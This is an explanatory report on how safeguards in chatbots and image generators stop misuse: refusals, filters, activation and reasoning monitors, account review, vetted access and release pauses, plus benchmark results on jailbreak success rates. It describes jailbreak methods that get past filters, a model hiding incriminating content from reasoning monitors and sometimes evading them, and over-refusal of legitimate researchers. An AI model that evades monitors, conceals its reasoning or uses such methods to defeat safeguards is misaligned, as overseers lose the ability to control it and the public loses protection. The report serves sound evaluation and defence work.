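# Safeguards in Chatbots and Image Generators: How Well They Stop Malicious Use Across Products and Versions

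## What the safeguards are and where they sit

Safeguards in chatbots and image generators are the measures companies take to stop people from using these products to plan attacks, commit fraud, abuse others or carry out other crimes. The products include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Some safeguards are inside the AI, which its makers have trained to refuse certain requests. Outside the AI, companies use automatic filters on what people type and what comes back, hidden instructions, and rules about who may hold an account. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, found that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

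Misuse and harm to the user are different problems, though they are easily confused. Misuse occurs when a person wants the product's help to hurt someone else or break the law. In harm to the user, the person using the product is the one in danger, for example someone who mentions self-harm and gets a reply that encourages it. GAO's definition of malicious use covers both, and many tests combine them in one score, but they call for different responses. The product should refuse to help someone plan a bombing, while a person in crisis needs a helpline number and a calming conversation.

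### The model and the four ways to reach it

The model is a trained network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into text or a picture. Before anyone uses the model, a company can make it safer by removing harmful material from the training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with classifiers (automatic filters that judge whether content is harmful), and by training the model to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, separates this work on the model from the monitoring and filtering that a company adds when people start using it. The platform is the whole product people use, including the model and those additions.

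People reach a model in four ways, and each carries a different set of safeguards.

The consumer app, meaning the company's own website or phone app, normally has the most safeguards. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, describes it as the model behind the company's full safety layer, tied to a logged-in account.

The developer interface, or API, through which other software sends requests to the model, tends to have fewer safeguards. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers: protections that nobody can switch off, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. The adjustable filters are off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings* guide. OpenAI relies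 more on monitoring its customers. According to its *Safety checks* guide, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, warns an organization whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk, and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

Many people use the developer interface without knowing it, through an app that another firm has built on top. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) gives the example of Snapchat's My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology. When a My AI user reports a bad answer, the report goes to Snapchat, not OpenAI. The company that made the model may have no contact with the person typing. As a partial remedy, OpenAI recommends but does not require that the outside firm attach an ID code to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead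 of the whole firm. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* page offers similar advice.

The fourth way is to download the model. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can copy the files and run them on their own machines. A downloaded copy still has its trained refusals, though users can remove them. It does not include the company's filters or account rules, and the company cannot recall it.

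| Way of access | Refusals trained into the model | The company's filters | Checks on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own app | Yes | The full set | Usually a login, sometimes proof of age or identity; the company can ban the account |
| Another firm's app, built on the developer interface | Yes | A basic set, plus whatever the other firm adds | The other firm may know the user; the model's maker often does not |
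| The developer interface, used directly | Yes | A basic set, partly optional | The company knows the account holder |
| A downloaded model | Yes, until someone removes them | None | None |

### One request, from login to account review

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest public description of what happens when someone asks a consumer app for help making a dangerous virus easier to grow. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new release, and it includes the developer's own safety tests.

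The first check is on the account, as companies increasingly want to know who is asking. The measures on Anthropic's *Safeguards* help page include identity verification, age assurance and a verification program for cybersecurity work. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It also makes the model refuse more often for accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so two people who type the same words can get different replies.

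The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which in some products can stop a request by itself. Steel and colleagues found that Meta AI's app blocked most of their attacks with a classifier before the model could answer. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower, specially trained model compares the reply with a list of forbidden kinds of help.

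The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. If the model starts to answer, output filters apply. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the app stops showing text while a second check runs, then either resumes the answer or blocks it.

The last stage, account review, can come well after the conversation. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, which may lead to closer monitoring, a stricter setting, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) page reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which about 1,500 succeeded. The ban total covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show how many users were dangerous.

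OpenAI argues that with all these layers, no single one has to hold. It says someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one bad answer matters less than whether refusals, blocks and bans wear the person down. That is plausible for laboratory work but less reassuring for attacks that take little troubleshooting. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four platforms responded with safeguards such as denying requests, deleting information and suspending accounts. Investigators got around these with common techniques, and each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours.

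Most of these safeguards are recent. In 2022 and 2023, companies relied mainly on lists of forbidden words and on training models to refuse. Google also had filters on its developer interface. By default, Google's *Safety settings* for the older PaLM models blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, whereas the Gemini interface now leaves its adjustable filters off. Developers turned to layered defenses against weapons in 2025, when several could not rule out that their new models had crossed danger thresholds and added heightened safeguards as a precaution. Cybersecurity safeguards followed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, was the company's first general-purpose model with protections for high cyber capability. OpenAI later reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more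 potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still included blocklists among its guardrails.

### The terms that testers use

A harmless hypothetical example can illustrate all of these safeguards. A crossword publisher runs a chatbot that explains how puzzles work but must not give away today's answers.

A chatbot refuses when it declines a request, and over-refuses when the request it declines is harmless. Over-refusal can obstruct legitimate work. The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safeguards that stop more harmful requests also tend to block more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it turned down 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to turn down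 and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%.

A jailbreak is any input that gets a product to give help its safeguards should block. Our solver might ask for a poem whose first letters spell out 7 across. A universal jailbreak is a reusable trick that works on most forbidden requests in a subject area, like a paragraph that a solver can paste in front of a question about any clue in any puzzle. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because one person can find one and many can use it. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

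The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden content. It depends heavily on what the tester counts as success. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, a second AI model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and again for how specific it was. An attack counted as successful only if both scores were at least 4, and 145 of 420 attacks (35%) met that standard. If vague or partial answers had also counted, the rate would have been the same or higher.

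Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a company might pay people to try to trick its chatbot before launch. Red-teaming was already common among the commercial developers surveyed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could have found or done without it. A chatbot that reveals crossword answers adds almost nothing if they are already printed on the back page, but a lot if they won't be published until next week. Uplift can also be saved time. GAO's investigators obtained information that was not new, but the chatbots assembled it into workable plans within hours, which GAO estimated would otherwise have taken weeks or months. A jailbreak therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but not how much the failure helped the user.

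### Why "is this chatbot safe?" has no answer on its own

How well a product's safeguards stop malicious use depends on its version, how people access it, the kind of harm and how hard the attacker tries.

The same product can run different model versions. When Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the app mostly gave them the small model GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5, whereas they had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the developer interface. The app did better, but they could not tell whether this was due to its filters or the different model. Versions also change fast: GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists two updates to it for October.

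The differences between versions can be enormous, as can the differences between kinds of harm within one version. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against several of its models. These are the shares that each one refused:

| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 98.3% |
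| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The low figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than they are, because OpenAI designed the prompts to break its earlier models and tested the models without the product's filters. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity figure was a very poor guide to how it handled the biology prompts.

The user's level of access matters just as much, even within a single version. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. For security professionals whom OpenAI had vetted, it completed 92%. OpenAI intends this gap because defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. But an attacker who gains control of a vetted account can get around the safeguards, and OpenAI lists the compromise of such an account as a threat.

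How well a safeguard holds also depends on how many times an attacker tries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update published that November, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. This can happen even when a product blocks most individual attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 7% and ten attempts, the result is 52%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their odds probably climb faster than the formula suggests. Accurate reports on the same chatbot can therefore seem to contradict each other if one tester tried once and another tried many times.

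Evidence on narrower versions of the question comes from several sources. Some researchers give many products the same list of harmful requests and count the refusals. Developers run the same tests on successive releases and publish the scores, mostly in system cards. Specialists attack a system for days or weeks, which gives an idea of how much time, skill and money getting past its safeguards takes. In undercover tests, investigators use the products as members of the public would, with every filter and account rule in place. Records of real misuse, such as company reports on banned accounts, police files and court cases, are the only source on people who actually meant harm, and they cover only those who were noticed.

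## How chatbots block harmful requests

A safeguard can stop only what it can detect. Trained refusals depend on the current conversation, filters on the text going in and out, and account reviews on a user's past activity. Each safeguard therefore misses different requests, and each has its own drawbacks for the company and for people with legitimate questions.

### Training the model to refuse

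Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, which teaches it to continue almost any text, harmful or not. The model learns to refuse requests at a later stage. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developer uses those scores to adjust the first model. If people keep preferring a refusal to a convincing phishing email, the first model becomes more likely to refuse to write such emails.

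Human comparisons are expensive and don't record why one reply was better, so developers also train models with written principles. In a method Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model replaces many of the human judgments by comparing replies against a list of principles. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, learn the company's safety policies directly and reason about how they apply. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this reasoning is more adaptable than fixed training but takes more computing power and time.

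Trained refusals add little to the cost of each request, but the training examples can't cover every way to phrase a harmful request. The model also can't check who is asking. This matters most for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In OpenAI's biology tests of the models alone, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless prompts handled without over-refusal was slightly lower for GPT-6 Astra, at 97.8% compared with 98.9%.

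### Giving partial help

Refusing outright is appropriate when a user asks for a working weapon, but not when a student and an attacker might both ask the same question. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argued that a general answer to a biology or cybersecurity question can be safe even when a detailed one would help an attacker. With GPT-5, it introduced safe completions, a form of training that rewards the model for giving as much help as the safety policy allows. The training focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the user seems malicious.

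OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model was safer than its older o3, which it had trained to refuse, especially on dual-use prompts. The models differ in many other ways that could explain this result, but OpenAI reports the same pattern in controlled experiments.

Safe completions mainly disadvantage professionals, who may need the details that the model leaves out. They also tend not to prevent harm that builds up over several replies. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permitted steps across conversations, accounts and tools.

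Partial help also makes test results harder to compare. SecureBio's BioTIER test counts a reply as a "soft" refusal if a panel of models judges that it doesn't really answer the question. A tester who counted only outright refusals would record the same reply as a failure of the safeguard.

### Filters on prompts and replies

The simplest filters score a text for each category of harm and block it if a score is too high. Google's adjustable filters in the Gemini API work this way, and developers choose the threshold. The score reflects how likely the text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a dangerous request in mild language can score low.

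Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, start from a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised a successor to these classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

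Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. When Fable's filters block a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Because the first version had blocked so many biology questions, Anthropic revised the filters in August, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

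Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defenses by breaking in; low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems; and benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and analyzing logs. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two groups, and they also block a large fraction of the third. They block even some benign requests as part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which consists of requests it would prefer to allow but blocks to miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin is wide because a hired tester and a criminal can make identical requests.

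These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other hacking, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out.

Anthropic also adjusts its filters to what each model can do. According to its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic lets both models scan source code for vulnerabilities, but may send requests to generate an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not redirect biology questions from Opus 5 to another model, because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks.

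Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. They can therefore block someone for words they never typed. According to the same page, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, so someone who tries thousands of variations on a biology request also pays for blocked attempts. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, and only in categories where false alarms are least common, such as biology.

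Visible blocks help honest users understand what happened, but they also help attackers test what gets through. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against helping with advanced AI development. In a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to ship, with very few false alarms. Visible ones take longer because they have to withstand probing. Anthropic nevertheless called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

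Companies can add a filter for a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model's new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This is strong protection against one known method, but the figure doesn't apply to unreported ones.

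A more flexible kind of filter uses a reasoning model to check text against a written policy. OpenAI, which calls its internal version Safety Reasoner, can change the policy faster than it could retrain an ordinary classifier. OpenAI recommends such models when speed is less important and either the subject is nuanced or developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. GPT-6 Astra's filter uses a model of this kind as its slower second tier.

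### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if malicious messages are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious messages but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million messages, the filter catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

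More generally, if *b* is the share of messages that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* this small, better detection hardly helps. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the answer at about 1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

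If each message came from a different account, a company that banned everyone its filter flagged would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Falling back to a weaker model does much less damage when the filter is wrong. A second check also helps. Suppose a slower monitor reviews the 10,100 alarms, confirms 99% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. About 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so roughly half are correct. But this assumes the monitor is as accurate on messages the first filter wrongly flagged as it is on other messages, and the wrongly flagged ones are probably harder than average.

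### Monitors inside the model

Some monitors check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before its reply reaches the user. A classifier can learn to associate patterns in these activations with harmful content. OpenAI first used activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor to its original constitutional classifiers that also uses activations. It runs a check that takes little compute on all traffic, and a stronger classifier then examines the prompt and reply together in suspicious exchanges.

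An attacker can disguise the words of a request, but the model still has to work out what they mean to help. In principle, that makes a classifier that checks activations harder to evade than a filter that checks only the text. The main drawback is that activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and tune these classifiers for each one. A false alarm also interrupts the reply while the second check runs. These classifiers learn from examples too, so they may miss kinds of harm their training didn't cover.

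Other monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI runs one on GPT-6 Astra when the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. This monitor looks for misalignment, which here means the model acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It is a weak defense against misuse because a model that helps a criminal may be following the user's instructions.

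The reasoning monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to GPT-6 Astra on Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces. On another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't link them or pause the conversation automatically. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

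### Action against accounts

A series of requests can be alarming even if each one seems innocent. The GPT-5.6 system card describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to get practical help with a biological weapon can lead to an account review. OpenAI also gives its cybersecurity monitors more of the surrounding conversation for users it considers high risk.

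This kind of review requires records of what people have typed, and sometimes staff to read them, which costs money and reduces users' privacy. It works best against persistent users. Someone who needs only one answer may get it before any pattern appears, and someone who spreads the work over several accounts makes the pattern harder to see on each.

### Restricted access for vetted users

The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs.

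OpenAI has similar programs for cybersecurity and biology. Its Daybreak Blue access for cyber defenders raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on authorized attack exercises from 7.4% to 76.9%. This access has limits, and the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

Vetting takes time, and programs built around organizations are less useful to independent researchers. Vetting also does little to stop an approved person from using the model outside the approved work. Their credentials are real, so only the remaining filters and monitors can detect such use.

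### Holding back a release

If a company doubts its safeguards, it can delay a model or limit who gets it. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to release it more widely later.

Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 with very broad filters because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By November 2026, however, the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, doesn't define that standard.

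Johnson's article treats this pause and a separate delay of at least six weeks as one event. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the separate delay applies to the initial training of Anthropic's next model. The main purpose of that delay was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. In August of that year, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in one stage of training on its latest models while it strengthened security and monitoring in its research systems, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Neither training delay was a response to poor misuse filters.

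Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The release pause is consistent with that view. Anthropic already ran classifiers on every Fable request but judged them inadequate for stronger models. A pause is the only safeguard that no jailbreak can defeat, since the public has no model to attack. But it costs the company sales and denies honest users the new model. It also does nothing about models already available, from Anthropic or anyone else.

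### What the companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their safeguards in some detail. The entries for Google come from its two guides to safety settings and GAO's covert tests, and those for Meta and xAI come only from outside testers. A dash means these sources don't mention the measure, but the company may still have it.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
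| Refusals | Trained in, with safe completions | Trained in | GAO's testers had requests denied | — | GAO's testers had requests denied |
| Filters on text | Two tiers, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | On every Fable request, for biology, cybersecurity and AI development | Fixed filters for severe harms; adjustable ones off by default | Steel and colleagues met a prompt filter in the app | — |
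| Monitors on internal activity | For higher-risk uses | Described in January 2026 | — | — | — |
| Account measures | Warnings, stricter settings, bans | Identity and age checks, bans | — | — | — |
| Vetted access | Cybersecurity and biology | Cybersecurity and biology | — | — | — |
| Limited or delayed release | GPT-5.6 began with trusted partners | General release of new frontier models paused | — | — | — |

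A fuller column is evidence of more disclosure, but not necessarily of better protection. OpenAI's public account summarizes a longer report that the company keeps internal, partly because some details could help attackers.

The most elaborate safeguards in the table, OpenAI's two-tier system and Fable's classifiers, concentrate on weapons and hacking, where one successful misuse could do enormous damage. Requests for help with a romance scam or a harassment campaign may face fewer barriers, even on the same product.

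### How much several layers add

Suppose a product has three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three, which is 1 in 1,000. If every layer misses the same requests, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

In real products, the layers probably overlap partly in what they miss, because a request that gets past one layer is likely to be harder than average for the next to catch. If the first layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the second misses half of those, and the third misses half of what remains, 2.5% get through. That is a quarter of the rate for one layer alone, but 25 times the 0.1% that would get through three independent layers that each miss 10%. Multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards can therefore make a product look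 much safer than it is.

Adding a second filter doesn't always catch more harmful requests. OpenAI's slow reasoner checks only conversations that the fast classifier has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either one misses it. If the classifier missed 5% of harmful requests and the reasoner missed 10% of the rest, together they would miss 14.5%, more than either alone. In exchange, the arrangement saves computing power and reduces false alarms.

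OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards", to try to make the layers fail on different requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which the model's own refusals almost completely failed but the other safeguards still blocked the requests. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening, while all the variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers.

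Training the model and the classifier separately can't remove every weakness they share. If a dangerous project looks like ordinary research, the model, the classifier and a human reviewer may all misjudge it for the same reason. A gap in the company's written policy can also affect every safeguard built on it.

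## The same test set given to many products

A shared benchmark is the most direct way to compare companies' safeguards; the companies' own descriptions don't show whose work best. A tester sends the same harmful requests to many models and counts how often each one gives harmful help. The ranking can change depending on which requests the tester picks, whether the tester disguises them, and who judges the replies.

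### How a shared benchmark works

The tester starts with a fixed list of harmful requests, often a few hundred, sorted by kind of harm. A program sends every request to every model with the same settings, usually through the developer interface. A judge then labels each reply safe or unsafe. The judge is usually another AI model with written instructions, because people would take too long to read tens of thousands of replies.

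The score, or safe rate, is the percentage of replies that the judge labels safe. In most of these tests, a reply counts as safe if the model refuses or answers without giving harmful help. When the requests are jailbreaks, the safe rate is 100% minus the attack success rate.

Scores for leading models used to be hard to compare because developers chose their own tests. A review cited in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project, tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

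HarmBench is a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. A model can have two very different HarmBench scores, both correct, because testers use the requests in different ways. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety project sends each request unchanged, whereas the original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge.

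Some testers generate the requests automatically from a written policy. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, used this method in 10 areas of safety and found average scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. Contreras works for Aymara AI, which developed the testing platform and has an interest in showing that models differ.

### Plain and disguised requests

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), led by Fudan University in Shanghai, tested seven models that were current in January 2026, covering text, image reading and image generation. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, so the rankings are out of date, but the results still show how much the method matters.

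Five of the seven models answer in text. The first test used requests from five existing benchmarks. Most were undisguised, but some included simple tricks such as role-play. The second test applied 30 kinds of jailbreak to each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 91.59% in the first test and 54.26% in the second. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 88.06% and 41.17%.

BBQ, one of the five benchmarks in the first test, measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers multiple-choice questions. This has little to do with misuse, so the table gives the average with and without BBQ.

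| Model | Safe rate, first test | First test without BBQ | Safe rate under attack | Requests that held against all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 6 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 85.3% | 41.2% | 2 of 100 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 84.9% | 31.4% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 89.0% | 33.4% | 0 of 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 65.8% | 46.4% | 4 of 100 |

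Without BBQ, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL rises from fourth place to second, one point behind GPT-5.2. Some of the remaining gaps could be due to chance, because three of the five benchmarks contributed only 100 questions each, and a score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

In their summary, Ma and colleagues place Grok 4.1 Fast "last or near-last across all dimensions", but their own results contradict this. Grok was clearly the worst at refusing ordinary harmful requests, but it ranked second at resisting jailbreaks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The results on ordinary requests therefore didn't predict which of these two models would resist jailbreaks better.

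GPT-5.2's fall from 91.59% to 54.26% doesn't isolate the effect of the jailbreaks, because the two tests used different requests. The second set may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop.

GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer under attack if it had been scored on refusals alone. The judge labeled 80.76% of its replies as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so at least a quarter of all its replies were refusals that the judge did not label safe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model may decline at first and then give the harmful content anyway. That share is surprisingly large, though, and some of it may be the judge's mistakes.

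Results also depended on the kind of attack. Fixed templates, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules, had limited success. The most reliable attacks were conversations in which another AI read each reply and adjusted its next message. These take more computing power but work on models that have learned to recognize the standard tricks.

### Pictures as input and output

The same five models also answered requests that combined text with pictures. GPT-5.2 scored 92.14% on ordinary harmful requests and 97.24% under attack. Grok 4.1 Fast also did better under attack, though only very slightly, and the other three did worse.

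The model probably looked safer under jailbreaks because the two tests again used different requests, and the picture attacks were ready-made examples that didn't adapt to the model. Ma and colleagues left out adaptive picture attacks because producing them is slow and unstable, but they considered it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist those too. Its text results are a reason to doubt that, since its safeguards held for only 6 of 100 requests once the testers had tried 30 different attacks.

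Safeguards sometimes failed without a jailbreak. ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 gave procedural help with a biological attack in reply to an undisguised request that included two pictures.

The remaining two models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, generate images. Each refused about 21% of 315 openly harmful prompts. Nano Banana Pro either refused or produced a harmless picture in 52% of cases, and Seedream did so in 40%. The report's summary gives 60% and about 48% for the same test without explaining the difference, but Nano Banana Pro scores higher in both sets of figures.

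Under attack, the summary makes Seedream look far worse, with a "safe" score of 19.67% compared with 54% for Nano Banana Pro. But this score counts only harmless pictures and leaves out refusals, so a model loses points for blocking a request. The share of prompts that produced a harmful picture is more informative. These are the figures for GenBreak, the stronger of the two attack methods:

| Kind of picture | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
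|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 25% | 19% |
| Hate | 33% | 84% |

Seedream did better on nudity and violence, where it refused more than half of the prompts, but it refused only 11% of the hate prompts. Both models let through nudity more often when it was painted or sketched than when photorealistic.

A third image test used scenarios based on China's rules for generative AI. Nano Banana Pro produced prohibited pictures in 27.97% of cases and Seedream in 32.47%. Both did poorly on privacy and intellectual property, where a prohibited picture may not look alarming.

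### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, avoids the problem of comparing different requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe an early version of its jailbreak benchmark, which starts with 1,200 harmful requests and then turns those same requests into jailbreaks. They define the difference as the resilience gap:

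resilience gap = safe rate on the original requests − safe rate on the jailbreak versions.

Across 39 open-weight models, which the consortium doesn't name, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, a drop of about 20 points. Every model did worse. The drop was about 24 points for weapons of mass destruction and 6 points for sexual content.

A small gap doesn't always mean that a model is safe. On sexual content, the models' safe rate was only 59.28% before any jailbreak, so it had less room to fall. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 80%, but the second model is still much safer.

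The gap also depends on the mix of attacks. The benchmark gives every attack method equal weight, and the methods ranged from very effective to almost useless. Adding more of the almost useless methods would shrink the gap even if the models stayed the same.

### When the judge is wrong

Goel and colleagues are unusually open about their judge's error rates. They tested five candidates on examples built from 921 cases with known answers and chose the one with the best balance of errors. It still passed 17.1% of harmful replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe replies as harmful. One rejected candidate almost never flagged a safe reply but missed 84.8% of harmful ones.

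Errors of this size can distort the resilience gap. If *s* is the true share of safe replies, a judge with these error rates would report a safe rate of

0.703*s* + 0.171(1 − *s*).

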